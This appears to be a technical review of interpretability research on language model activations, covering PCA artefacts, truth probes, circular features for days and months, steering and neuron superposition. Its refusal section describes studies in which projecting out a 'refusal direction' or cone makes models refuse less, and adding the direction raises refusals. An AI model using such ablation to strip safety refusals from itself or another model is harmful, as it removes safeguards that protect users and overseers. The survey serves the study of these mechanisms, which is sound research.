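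Delisle and Tan tested whether the first component carried information about content by training probes to classify texts by sentiment, topic or emotion in four tasks. In eight models, probes on the full activations averaged 79 to 86 per cent accuracy. Removing the first component changed accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points. Probes that used only the first component averaged 38 to 40 per cent, worse than probes on 20 randomly chosen sparse autoencoder features.

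Researchers sometimes interpret top components as token frequency or position, and some evidence supports this. *A Single-Layer Model Can Do Language Modeling* (2026) describes a small model in which the top component of the internal state matched the state's average. When converted into predictions, this direction favoured the most common tokens in the training data, such as the comma, "and" and "the".

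Delisle and Tan's measurements in larger models are less supportive. In Pythia-1.4B, the size of the first component's score had a rank correlation of about 0.55 with token frequency, but its correlation with the activation's length exceeded 0.999. In all eight models they tested, a linear prediction from the first component explained less than 2 per cent of the variance in log frequency, while one from the full activation explained over 90 per cent. For log position, the first component explained 17 to 26 per cent. Some random directions did about as well, unless the researchers made them orthogonal to the first component. Models clearly represent both frequency and position, but we shouldn't assume that the first component is either of them.

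A component that carries little content can still be essential to the model. When Delisle and Tan replaced the value of such a component with its average, the prediction error rose from 2.6 to 8.4 nats per token in Qwen-2.5-7B and from 2.6 to 4.6 in Llama-3.1-8B (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Using the average for the same position in the text instead returned Llama's error to its original level, but Qwen's only fell to 4.4. So Llama needs the large value in the right place but not its variation from one text to another.

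A common remedy is to divide every entry by its standard deviation before running PCA. *Everyone Was Right* (2026), which studies how models represent parts of speech and grammatical roles, does this because a few entries would otherwise dominate any subspace estimated from the raw activations. Rescaling also changes the angles between feature directions and amplifies entries that hardly vary, and the components can still blend features. In the 120-degree example, both entries already have the same standard deviation, so rescaling does not break the tie.

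### Smooth variation and wave-shaped components

PCA can also produce regular patterns that are easy to mistake for discoveries. If activations change gradually along a sequence, such as positions in a text or years in history, the scores on each component tend to trace a wave.

The scores of T examples on one component form an eigenvector of the T-by-T table of inner products between their centred activations. Suppose the examples lie evenly around a circle and the inner product of examples s and t depends only on the distance between them, so it equals c(t − s). Multiplying the table by a cosine wave that completes a whole number of cycles gives

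sum over s of c(t − s) cos(ωs) = [sum over r of c(r) cos(ωr)] cos(ωt)

The result is the same wave multiplied by a constant, so the wave is an eigenvector, and so is the sine. If nearby examples are similar and distant ones are not, slow waves have the largest eigenvalues, so they are the first principal components.

PCA can return oscillating components even when none of the features oscillates. Consider a process with eight stages in a cycle and eight features with orthogonal unit directions. Each feature switches on at its own stage, stays on for four stages and then switches off. The inner product between two stages' activations is the number of features they share, which is 4, 3, 2, 1 or 0 depending on how far apart the stages are in the cycle. After centring, the first two components are a cosine and a sine that each complete one cycle over the eight stages, and together they explain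 85 per cent of the variance. Each component combines at least six of the eight features. The two components have equal eigenvalues, so PCA can return any rotation of the pair.

The effect is also known in other fields. *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* (2014) explains that signals whose statistics do not depend on position have roughly sinusoidal principal components, which become exactly sinusoidal only in the limit of very large signals. In neuroscience, Shinn (2023) showed that PCA can find "phantom oscillations" in data that contain no oscillations. In *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, Dyer and Kording (2023) take this result as a warning that a method that optimizes one statistical property may not return the most intuitive explanation.

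Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace such waves to how often words occur together. They assume that this frequency, relative to how common each word is, depends only on the distance between the two words on some scale, such as the number of years between two dates. From this they prove that each principal component of the word embeddings is a sine wave along that scale, and derive its frequency and amplitude. The predictions closely match word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal representations of large language models.

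These waves reflect a real regularity in text, so they are not an artefact in the sense of being noise. But no single component represents the year. A slow wave distinguishes early dates from late ones, and faster waves add detail. Karkada and colleagues found that a linear probe for the year became more precise with each component they included. (Concepts that return to their starting point, such as the months, raise further questions about what counts as one feature.)

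*From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) gives two signs of phantom oscillations: each component has its own frequency, and lower frequencies explain more variance. The study examined a network trained on data about atomic nuclei and found that the first two components separated even from odd proton numbers. Even and odd numbers alternate at every step, which is the highest possible frequency. Smoothness alone would have put that pattern in the last components, so the network had probably learned something about nuclei.

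### PCA on contrast pairs

To find a component for a particular concept, researchers often run PCA on the differences between paired activations. If two texts differ only in the concept, subtracting one activation from the other should cancel everything else. *Representation Engineering* uses this idea to find its reading vectors, and others have used it to look for a representation of truth without labels.

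The cancellation is rarely complete. As Schouten and Bloem point out, the variance of a difference along any direction is

Var(v · h⁺) + Var(v · h⁻) − 2 Cov(v · h⁺, v · h⁻)

A feature with a large enough variance can therefore dominate the differences even if it is almost the same in both texts. Suppose truth takes the values ½ and −½ in the two members of a pair, with the order varying from pair to pair. The difference in truth is then 1 or −1, with variance 1. Suppose a topic feature, represented in an orthogonal direction, has variance 100 and a correlation of 0.99 between the members of a pair. The difference in topic has variance 100 + 100 − 198 = 2, so the top component of the differences is the topic direction.

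Schouten and Bloem's contrast-based method avoids this error by comparing the variance of the differences with the original variance. In the version that subtracts the original variance, truth scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and topic scores 2 − 200 = −198, so truth ranks first.

They compared the two approaches on activations from layer 16 of Llama-2-7B. At the full stop that ends each statement, the top component of the differences classified statements about city locations with 51 per cent accuracy, which is no better than guessing, while the contrast-based method reached 99 per cent. PCA did as well or nearly as well on several other datasets. The table also shows the most accurate of the first five components:

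| Dataset | Top component | Best of the first five | Contrast-based method |
|---|---|---|---|
| City locations | 51% | 97% (second) | 99% |
| Comparisons | 56% | 94% (fourth) | 93% |
| Amazon reviews | 53% | 92% (second) | 93% |
| Spanish translations | 99% | 99% (first) | 99% |
| IMDB reviews | 87% | 87% (first) | 89% |

In the three failures, PCA found a direction that separated true from false, but ranked it second or fourth. The main fault was therefore the ranking. Someone with labels could have chosen the right component, but the method was meant to work without them.

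The choice of token also mattered. At the word that gives the answer, just before the full stop, the top component reached 99 per cent on cities, 100 per cent on comparisons and 94 per cent on the Amazon reviews. The two members of a pair contain different words there, so the difference between the answers is more likely to dominate the variance. Other variation is apparently more prominent by the full stop.

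Other label-free methods can also depend on variance, as PCA does. Contrast-Consistent Search trains a probe so that its probabilities for a statement and its negation sum to one, and a second term in the objective favours confident answers. If the probe's weights have a fixed length, it can only become more confident by pointing along directions in which activations vary a lot. When Schouten and Bloem trained probes on the IMDB reviews with the confidence term alone, the probes' directions had an average cosine similarity above 0.5 with the first principal component.

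The order of subtraction can also affect what PCA finds. If a researcher always subtracts the false text's activation from the true one's, the average of the differences is the mean difference m. Centring the differences, PCA's usual first step, then removes m, which is the direction the researcher wanted. Varying the order from pair to pair or skipping the centring avoids this.

### When a component does isolate a feature

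PCA works well when one source of variation dominates and the data hold most others constant. Labelled data make this precise. If half the examples have the label, the covariance matrix splits into two parts:

C = S + ¼ m mᵀ

S is the covariance within the classes, and m is the difference between their means. The first principal component lies close to m when ‖m‖²/4 is much larger than the variance within the classes in every direction. Marks and Tegmark's short, uniform statements came close to meeting this condition. Averaging also helps because it reduces S. In Lu and colleagues' work on the Assistant Axis, averaging over each role removed much of the variation between individual replies.

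*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) reports that PCA separated several factors at once. Each token in the training data combined several simpler identities. Before training, plots of the token embeddings along the top components showed no structure. After 500,000 training steps, successive pairs of components, from the first two to the eleventh and twelfth, grouped the tokens by different identities. PCA could separate the factors because the trained model stored each one in its own small subspace. The researchers also knew the factors in advance, so they could recognize them in the plots.

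If the concept is not the largest source of variation, researchers can use labels to choose a component. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) looks for a direction that separates two languages, using activations at the end of sentences in each. It computes 150 components and keeps the one with the largest Cohen's d, the gap between the two languages' average scores divided by their standard deviation. Using labels corrects the ranking, but the chosen component still blends features because it must be orthogonal to all the others. Researchers who have labels can also use the mean difference, which does not have this restriction.

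The formula for C also limits what we can infer when PCA and the mean difference agree. If the label tracks several features, a first component close to m contains the same mixture as m. In the Assistant Axis study, the two directions agree, but they could still be up to about 45 degrees apart. Even a cosine of 1 would show only that the labelled groups account for most of the variance.

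## Concepts that take up more than one direction

Some concepts take up more than one direction, so there is no single direction for a method to find. For example, a language model can store the day of the week as a point on a circle, which needs two dimensions. In the earlier cases, the methods can miss a concept's direction or blend it with others, but a better method might find it.

### Irreducible features

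Any two numbers can be written as a pair and called a two-dimensional feature, so the term needs a stricter test. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, let a feature's value f_j be a short list of numbers. The linear picture then becomes

h = V_1 f_1 + V_2 f_2 + … + V_n f_n

where the matrix V_j has one column for each of the feature's dimensions. A feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of its values splits them into two parts, a and b, that meet either of these conditions:

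- **The parts are independent.** Knowing a tells us nothing about b, so p(a, b) = p(a) p(b). The latitude and longitude of places are an example.
- **The values are a mixture.** They fall into two groups that do not overlap, and in one of the groups b is constant. A code for dog breeds that gives each breed its own axis is an example, because no two breeds are active together.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift can split it into independent parts or separate out a share of its points that needs fewer dimensions. Points spread evenly around a circle form an irreducible feature. Their coordinates, cos θ and sin θ, are uncorrelated but not independent, because if one is 0, the other must be 1 or −1. Rotating the axes gives the same circle, so the coordinates stay dependent. No share of the points can be separated out onto a line, because a straight line contains at most two of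 them.

Real activations never meet such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close they come. Their separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two axes over all rotations. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Their mixture index is the largest share of examples that fits in a narrow band around a line. For the days of the week in GPT-2, the separability index was 0.95 bits and the mixture index was 47.5 per cent. Typical groups of directions in the same model looked more reducible on both indices.

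Taken literally, the definition would classify seven exact points as a mixture, because a line through Monday and Tuesday contains two sevenths of the examples. It therefore matters whether positions between the days have meaning, and in Mistral 7B they do. The activation for "very early on Monday" lies closer to Sunday than the activation for "Monday" does, and the activation for "very late on Monday" lies closer to Tuesday.

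### What a probe and PCA find on a circle

Let u_1 and u_2 be orthogonal directions of length one, and number the days from t = 0 for Monday to t = 6 for Sunday. Suppose the layer stores

h = cos(2πt/7) u_1 + sin(2πt/7) u_2

A readout direction of length one at angle φ in this plane gives the score cos(2πt/7 − φ), which is one coordinate of the point. Training a probe to recognize Monday gives φ = 0. Training one to recognize the weekend gives an angle halfway between Saturday and Sunday:

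| Day | Score of the Monday probe | Score of the weekend probe |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | −0.62 |
| Wednesday | −0.22 | −1.00 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | −0.62 |
| Friday | −0.90 | 0.22 |
| Saturday | −0.22 | 0.90 |
| Sunday | 0.62 | 0.90 |

With suitable thresholds, both probes classify every day correctly. But each score contains only part of the information about which day it is. The Monday probe, for example, gives Tuesday and Sunday the same score. Accuracy alone could therefore mislead a researcher into concluding that the model has a Monday direction and a weekend direction.

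Steering shows the problem more clearly. Adding one unit of the weekend direction to Friday's activation moves it closest to Saturday, and adding it to Monday's moves it closest to Sunday. Wednesday lies exactly opposite the weekend, so the same addition moves it to the centre of the circle, which doesn't correspond to any day. "Two days later" is also a rotation, by 103 degrees, rather than a single direction, so it requires a different shift for each day. The seven shifts add up to zero, so the mean difference between the later days' activations and the original days' is also zero.

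If the days are equally common, the covariance matrix within the plane is ½I. PCA therefore finds the plane, but the axes it returns within the plane are arbitrary, as they are whenever variances are tied. Identifying the day requires both components.

### Circles that models use

Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to search for such features without choosing a concept first. A sparse autoencoder uses few directions at a time, so it tends to cover a circle with many similar directions, each for a small arc. The researchers grouped directions with high cosine similarity, reconstructed the activations from one group at a time, and examined the principal components of each reconstruction. In GPT-2 they found circles for days, months and the years of the twentieth century, which ranked 9th, 28th and 15th for irreducibility among 1,000 groups. They also found circles for days and months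 in Mistral 7B.

The circle usually appeared in the second and third principal components. The first component measured intensity, meaning how strongly a day was present. Intensity also set the circle's radius, so the whole shape resembled a cone. A researcher who kept only the first component could not have told which day was present.

To find out whether models use the circles, the researchers gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is":

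| Model | Days, correct out of 49 | Months, correct out of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-2 did about as well as guessing, even though it has the circles. A model can therefore represent a concept in this form without being able to calculate with it.

In the other two models, the researchers fitted a linear map from the top five principal components of the activation, at the token for the starting day or month, to the matching point on a circle. They then moved the point to a different day or month and set the rest of the activation to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this shifted the model's answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the new day or month. Moving the point usually worked better than replacing the top five components. The researchers also tried other angles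 and distances of up to twice the normal radius from the centre, and concluded that Mistral uses the angle to determine the day.

They repeated the intervention in Mistral with the plane that the sparse autoencoder had found in layer 8. In that layer, it was slightly less effective than the fitted plane, changing the average gap between the scores of the old and new answers to −2.01, against −2.58 for the fitted plane (lower is better). Two layers earlier, the autoencoder's plane still reached −2.32, but the plane fitted in layer 8 had almost no effect, at 0.03. The supervised fit had apparently picked up details specific to its layer.

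These experiments are good evidence that Mistral and Llama use two-dimensional features for this task, but they don't show how common such features are. Engels and colleagues found few others they could interpret. They could not tell whether few exist, whether most multi-dimensional features have more than two dimensions, or whether the search missed them.

### Twelve features in a circle

A circle of months does not have to be a single feature. Suppose each month is a separate yes/no feature with its own direction

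w_j = cos(2πj/12) u_1 + sin(2πj/12) u_2

When exactly one month is active, the activation h equals that month's vector w_j. A two-dimensional feature whose value is a point on the circle produces the same activations. Engels and colleagues test only the resulting cloud of points, so their tests cannot distinguish separate month features from a single two-dimensional feature.

Prieto and colleagues show how separate features could end up arranged in a circle. They recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each of a set of Wikipedia passages, then trained an autoencoder with a ReLU to compress each record into 1,000 numbers. Each feature is the presence of one word, so the features are known. January appears with February or December more often than with August, and PCA on just the month entries of the original data gives a circle. The autoencoder's directions for the months formed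 the same circle.

In this autoencoder, overlap between related words helps reconstruction. As in Vompa's example, "December" raises the score for "Christmas", while the contributions of all twelve months to "Christmas" nearly cancel. The effect is stronger for rarer words. The network could barely reconstruct "Beatles" when it was the only word in the input, but in 81 per cent of the test passages containing it, the surrounding words improved its reconstruction. The earlier toy models of Elhage and colleagues behaved similarly, giving correlated features orthogonal directions when there was room and otherwise placing them close together.

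A linear decoder recovered the months with an R² of 0.98, although no two of their directions were orthogonal. The months often appear without one another, so a linear decoder could not separate all twelve this well in two dimensions. Their directions must therefore extend well beyond the plane in which they form a circle, so a plot of two components does not show that a concept has only two dimensions.

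Prieto and colleagues distinguish presence-coding features, which record whether something is there, from value-coding features, which record a quantity such as a coordinate or an angle. To tell them apart, they suggest checking whether the features' arrangement follows the correlations in the data. Networks trained on modular addition (arithmetic that wraps around, like hours on a clock) arrange numbers in circles even when every pair of numbers appears together equally often. Correlation cannot explain those circles, but they can be explained by the calculation, which requires sines and cosines.

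They also trained a network to say in which direction one US city lies from another, using pairs with no correlations between cities. A linear probe recovered the coordinates of cities it had not seen, with an R² of 0.98. The researchers then removed either the directions that coded the values or everything else:

| Network | Accuracy before | Only the value directions kept | Value directions removed |
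|---|---|---|---|
| City directions | 98% | 93% | 22% |
| Modular addition | 100% | 94% | 3% |

Widening the layer can also help distinguish the cases. As the word autoencoder gained dimensions, the months moved towards separate orthogonal directions and their circle disappeared, while the Roman numerals kept their order for longer. Extra dimensions do not remove the need for a circle when a network uses the angle in a calculation.

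For days and months in language models, both accounts may be right. These words have cyclic correlations in text, and Karkada and colleagues' results on word statistics support that origin. But Mistral also calculates with the angle, and it still responds to the circle when the rest of the activation is held at its average. The model could have learned the circle from these correlations during training and then learned to use it. The interventions show that the model uses the circle, but not how the circle arose.

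The position of "very early on Monday" between Sunday and Monday also fits both explanations. The model could represent the time of week as one continuous value, or it could combine a strong Monday feature with a weak Sunday one. An activation that represents two opposite months at once would be a better test. If the months are separate features that share one plane, their directions should cancel in that plane, whereas a single angle cannot take two values.

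### True and false

Even a concept with two labels may need more than one direction. Researchers using truth probes mostly assume that falsehood is the opposite of truth, so they read a low score as "false". *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) tested this assumption in 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters. The data covered city locations, medical uses of drugs and word definitions. Besides true and false statements, it included statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", which a model has no basis for calling true or false.

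One study trained separate probes to distinguish true statements from everything else and false statements from everything else. If truth lay on a single axis, the two probes' directions should have a cosine near −1, but they were much less opposed. The effective rank of the pair, which is 1 for a single axis and 2 for two orthogonal directions, averaged 1.93. Probes trained only on true and false statements often confidently labeled invented statements as true or false.

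A single truth axis could still produce this result if the model also represents whether it recognizes the things in a statement. Suppose the coordinates are truth and familiarity, and the average activations are (1, 1) for true statements, (−1, 1) for false ones and (0, −1) for invented ones. Subtracting the average of the other two classes gives

- true against the rest: (1.5, 1)
- false against the rest: (−1.5, 1)

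The two directions have a cosine of −0.38, although truth has a single direction, (1, 0). Both contain familiarity because both comparisons include the invented statements. The probes also had to separate the words that complete a claim from the other words in the sentence, which may add another shared component.

The result therefore does not prove that truth is an irreducible two-dimensional feature. But once a third class is possible, a probe for "true" and a probe for "false" make different distinctions, and reversing one does not give the other. Polarity is a separate complication, in which the second direction depends on whether the statement contains "not".

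### Refusal

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction controls whether a language model refuses a request. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests, and projecting it out made them refuse less often. Later studies found many directions with similar effects.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used optimization to look for whole regions of such directions. They took orthogonal vectors b_1, …, b_N of length one and considered every combination

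r = λ_1 b_1 + … + λ_N b_N, with no λ below zero

These combinations form a cone. The optimization adjusted the vectors until both the vectors and directions sampled from the cone increased refusal when added and reduced it when projected out. The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions.

A cone may contain only one feature. Suppose refusal depends on a single readout in later layers, v = (b_1 + … + b_5)/√5. Each b_i has an inner product of 0.45 with v, so adding enough of any one of them increases refusal, even though they are orthogonal to one another. The projection results are harder to explain this way. Projecting out b_1 would remove only a fifth of a signal that lies along v, which would prevent a refusal only if the signal was already close to the threshold.

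Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing one direction can change how later layers compute another, even when the two are orthogonal. They therefore looked for directions that are unaffected by each other's removal, and still found more than one that controls refusal.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed mean-difference directions for 11 categories of refusal, including safety, missing information and requests that exceed the model's abilities. In Gemma-2-9B-IT, the directions typically had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 with one another, and some pairs were close to orthogonal. Yet steering with any of them raised refusals of harmful and harmless requests in much the same way. The choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal, such as whether the model cited a policy or asked for more information.

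A shared component would explain both findings. Let each category's direction be

r_i = 0.71 c + 0.71 s_i

where c is common to all categories, s_i is specific to one, and all these vectors are orthogonal with length one. Any two directions then have a cosine of 0.5, but steering with either adds the same amount of c. Joad and colleagues found a similar structure with sparse autoencoders: a core of entries that were active across many kinds of refusal, plus others specific to particular kinds.

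The cosines alone are weaker evidence for this structure. Most of the categories were compared with the same harmless prompts, so the same average was subtracted each time, which adds a common part to the directions. The prompts also differed in topic, which adds parts specific to each category that may have nothing to do with refusal. The projection experiment avoids some of this ambiguity. With the safety direction removed, models still refused about 30 to 50 per cent of requests in the categories unrelated to safety, so that direction did not contain everything that leads to a refusal.

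### One direction with several effects

A direction can also have several meanings, depending on how much of it is added. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) tested two assumptions researchers often make: that a longer vector means more of the same feature, and that adding two vectors combines their features.

He used gradient descent to find steering vectors that made common language models perform chosen tasks, such as writing with negative sentiment, and penalized vectors that changed the models' output in other ways. In one experiment, he found a single vector v and four strengths α_1 to α_4 such that adding α_i v induced task i and not the other three. In another, he found two vectors that each induced their own task but whose sum induced an unrelated third task.

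A few neurons are enough to see how this can happen. Let a be the amount of v in the activation, and suppose three neurons in the next layer combine to give

ReLU(a − 1) − 2 ReLU(a − 2) + ReLU(a − 3)

The output is zero up to a = 1, rises to 1 at a = 2, returns to zero at a = 3 and stays there. Four such groups with different thresholds could trigger four behaviours, each at a different value of a. If a_1 and a_2 are the amounts of two vectors, a neuron that computes ReLU(a_1 + a_2 − 1) outputs zero when only one vector is present at strength 1, and 1 when both are. That neuron could start a third behaviour and suppress the two that the vectors trigger separately.

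One objection is that optimized vectors are unnatural. Gradient descent can search thousands of dimensions for a vector with strange effects, whereas mean differences and sparse autoencoder directions come from activations that real texts produce. Hewitt sees no reason to call vectors derived from activations more natural. He argues that averages in high-dimensional spaces are odd too, and that optimized vectors steer better with fewer side effects. He asks anyone who relies on the distinction to define it precisely, and accepts that a suitable definition may exist.

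The circle of days supports part of Hewitt's reply. The weekend direction is an ordinary mean difference, but adding it to Wednesday's activation gives a point that no day produces. A direction computed by averaging real activations can therefore still produce a steered activation unlike any real one. The objection still applies to how often such effects occur. Hewitt searched for vectors with these properties, so his experiments show that they exist but not how common they are among directions found by other methods. In Mistral, the angle continued to determine the day when Engels and colleagues varied the distance from the centre of the circle.

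Hewitt's result is compatible with every feature having a direction, but it contradicts the converse, that every direction represents one feature at all strengths. In the neuron example, the layer could store its features as the linear picture describes and still respond to v in four different ways. Hewitt says that some directions may be truly linear, and that linear probes and steering often work well.

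The result therefore does not affect a probe's accuracy on ordinary text, because measuring accuracy does not involve adding anything to the activations. It matters when researchers use steering to decide what a probe has found. Shi and colleagues count a successful probe as weak evidence about a feature and ask for interventions to support stronger claims. But if steering with a probe's direction at one strength makes a model's writing more negative, that does not prove the direction represents negative sentiment. The same direction could induce something else at twice the strength, or when combined with another vector.

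## Whether superposition explains the mixing in trained models

Only one of the five causes of mixing described so far requires superposition:

| Cause | Does it require superposition? | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Feature directions overlap | No, two features in two dimensions can overlap | On balanced data, scores along the mean-difference direction change with another feature, and a different readout removes the change |
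| More features than dimensions | Yes, provided a decoder can still recover the values | The layer has more identifiable features than dimensions, and a nonlinear decoder reads some of them better than any linear one |
| Labels correlate with several features | No | The direction changes when the researcher rebalances the examples |
| PCA uses only variances and covariances | No | The components change when the features' variances change, or when the researcher draws a new sample |
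| The concept needs several dimensions | No | It takes two or more components to tell the concept's values apart |

A mixed direction does not prove that a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, because feature directions can overlap without superposition. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) points out that superposition is a property of a whole layer, and that showing it conclusively requires identifying more features than the layer has neurons. This is hard in a language model because nobody has a complete list of its features.

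### The residual stream and the MLP neurons

Large language models are mostly transformers, which alternate between two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between tokens, and MLP layers (short for multilayer perceptron) process each token separately. Both read from the residual stream and add their results to it. Each neuron in an MLP layer takes the inner product of its input with its own weights, adds a bias and applies a nonlinear function. The result is a single number a_i. The neuron then adds a_i times a fixed output vector o_i to the residual stream. Apart from a constant, a layer of N neurons changes the activation from h to

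h + a_1 o_1 + a_2 o_2 + … + a_N o_N

This sum has the same form as the linear picture, with neurons in place of features.

Gurnee and colleagues distinguish storing features in superposition from computing them in superposition. The residual stream only has to store features that the model has already computed, so later layers can read them. An MLP layer computes in superposition if it detects more features than it has neurons. Computing is harder than storing because the nonlinear function acts on the mixture of features that reaches each neuron.

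The pressure to compress is also much greater in the residual stream. Pythia-6.9B, the largest model Gurnee and colleagues studied, has about 524,000 MLP neurons. Each neuron adds an output vector to the residual stream, which has 4,096 dimensions, so there are 128 output vectors for each dimension.

### Compound words in early layers

The best-known evidence for superposition among a language model's neurons concerns two-word phrases whose meaning differs from that of their parts, such as "social security". Gurnee and colleagues searched seven Pythia models for neurons that respond to 21 such phrases, by training linear classifiers that could use only a few neurons at a time. Many single neurons distinguished a phrase almost perfectly from text that contained only one of its two words, but on a wider range of text, the same neurons responded to many unrelated phrases. For example, one neuron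 in the smallest model responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven".

Three neurons in one layer responded to "social security", and each also responded to other text, sometimes more strongly. Yet the sum of their values separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens in the data.

Such sums can detect more phrases than there are neurons. For example, nine neurons in a three-by-three grid form 12 lines of three: three rows, three columns and six diagonals, if diagonals wrap around the edges. Suppose each line has its own phrase, which sets the three neurons on that line to 1 and leaves the others at 0. Any two lines share at most one neuron, so the sum along a phrase's line is 3 when that phrase is present and at most 1 when a different phrase is. The nine neurons can therefore detect 12 phrases, although each neuron responds to four of them.

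This works because only one two-word phrase can end at any given token. If three other phrases could occur at once, each might set a different neuron on the same line to 1, and the sum would falsely reach 3. Gurnee and colleagues give this as the reason phrases suit superposition. Similarly, in the earlier example of two features in one dimension, the ReLU decoder failed only when both features were active.

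Gurnee and colleagues tested whether a rotation of the feature directions alone could explain their finding. The 50 most predictive individual neurons in a layer predicted the phrases better than the 50 most predictive random combinations of neurons. This suggests that something causes the model to align features with neurons, which a random rotation would not explain.

Another explanation is that the neurons represent parts of a concept. A model could represent "living female soccer player" with one neuron for living people, one for women and one for soccer. A classifier would need all three neurons, even though each has a single meaning. This explanation fits the phrase neurons less well, because they also respond to text with no obvious connection to the phrase.

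The weights also provide indirect evidence of superposition. In an idealized model of phrase detection in superposition, neurons have large input weights, and large negative biases that keep weak matches from activating them. The Pythia models showed this pattern mostly in the first quarter of their MLP layers. But a neuron that detected only one phrase would also need a negative bias to ignore each word on its own, so the pattern does not prove superposition.

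None of these tests measures how many features a layer has. Gurnee and colleagues argue instead that the number must be very large, since GPT-3 can probably recognize more people than it has neurons (5 million). This argument is plausible but not decisive, because a model could recognize each person from a combination of more general features, as in the soccer example, and so recognize more people than it has features.

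The same study also found neurons that seemed to have only one meaning, mainly in the middle layers, such as one that responded to French text. Even this evidence suggests that superposition among neurons is strongest in early layers and affects some neurons more than others.

### Activations as sums of a few directions

Another argument comes from the shape of the activations. If at most k features are active at once, every activation is a weighted sum of at most k feature directions. Suppose a layer stores eight features in three dimensions and at most two can be active. Its activations lie on 28 planes through the origin, one for each pair of features, and most of the space is empty. A point halfway between two activations usually combines four features and lies on none of the planes.

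If trained models work this way, a readout of a single rare feature should be close to zero on most tokens and occasionally much higher, as in the earlier calculation with a million features. But real probes usually give scores well away from zero on most tokens.

A probe may respond on many tokens because it combines many features. If it combines 50 independent features that are each active on 1 per cent of tokens, at least one of them is active on about 39 per cent of tokens. Alternatively, the concept may be active to some degree on almost every token, or the assumption that few features are active at once may be wrong. Probe scores alone cannot distinguish these explanations.

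The argument also predicts that moving an activation a short distance in an arbitrary direction should produce an activation the model never encounters. This might help explain why Hewitt could find a steering vector with four different effects. But models often tolerate small changes to their activations, which is hard to reconcile with this prediction unless later layers correct the errors.

Even clear clusters would be evidence of sparsity rather than superposition. Three orthogonal features, of which only one is active at a time, produce three separate rays in three dimensions. Three features in a plane also produce three rays, but only the second arrangement has more features than dimensions. We would have to count the directions that make up the clusters and compare that number with d. (Sparse autoencoders attempt this, but the number of directions they learn depends partly on a size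 that the researcher chooses.)

### The case for legible neurons

In 2026 several researchers argued that neurons are much easier to understand than the field had assumed. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata reconsiders an example he helped discover in 2019. A car feature in the image model InceptionV1 seemed to spread into several unrelated dog neurons. He and his colleagues took this to mean that the network stored "car" across the dog neurons so that later neurons could read it back. He now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and attributes the connections to ordinary generalization and composition.

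Cammarata also tested whether neurons become mixed because a network has too few of them. Almost no neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 were easy to interpret. After he improved the architecture without changing the model's size or training data, 99 to 100 per cent were. He then trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes. In smaller networks, the neurons represented broader categories, such as cars in general, but did not combine unrelated things. This is good evidence that a shortage of neurons did not cause the mixing in that model. The result may not carry over to language models, which have to recognize many more rare phrases and names.

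Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's values) in Qwen3-32B have one main job, and that another 7 per cent have two related jobs. He calls these figures preliminary and says they depend on how many weak responses one counts and what counts as a single job. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to steam engines and other voyages. He thinks most apparent mixing comes from neurons that gradually extend to related things. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself".

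*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines both what activates a neuron and what the neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates on text about two seemingly unrelated topics, a password-cracking tool and the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds the token "John", for John the Ripper and for the Gospel's author. Across the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

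In the grid of nine neurons, each of a phrase's three neurons can add a third of the phrase's meaning to the residual stream. But a neuron's output vector is fixed, so each neuron must also add a third of the meaning of each of the three other phrases it serves. One phrase would then produce its own meaning at full strength and nine unrelated meanings at one third strength. If language models used this arrangement widely, Shone and Dunlap should have found unrelated contributions much more often. The rate could still be higher than their overall figure in early layers, where Gurnee and colleagues found the phrase neurons.

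Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not among MLP neurons. She argues that superposition in both places would create too much interference, that correcting the errors probably wouldn't be worthwhile, and that compression is more necessary in the residual stream. A method for splitting a trained model's weights into separate parts found fewer active parts in the MLP layers than there were neurons. This suggests that the MLP layers had enough neurons without superposition, provided that the method found all the parts.

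Linsefors limits her claim to well-trained models that are close to full capacity, because superposition isn't necessary anywhere in a model with spare capacity.

### How secure the evidence about neurons is

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provides more detailed measurements for Cammarata's argument. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLP blocks called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of the expert neurons' values to zero on each token raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. Given a written description of a neuron, another model could predict with 95 per cent accuracy whether a passage would activate it, but the comparison passages were random text, which makes the task easier than distinguishing between related topics. Tigges and colleagues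 conclude that most neurons have one dominant role, and they accept that some combine unrelated roles.

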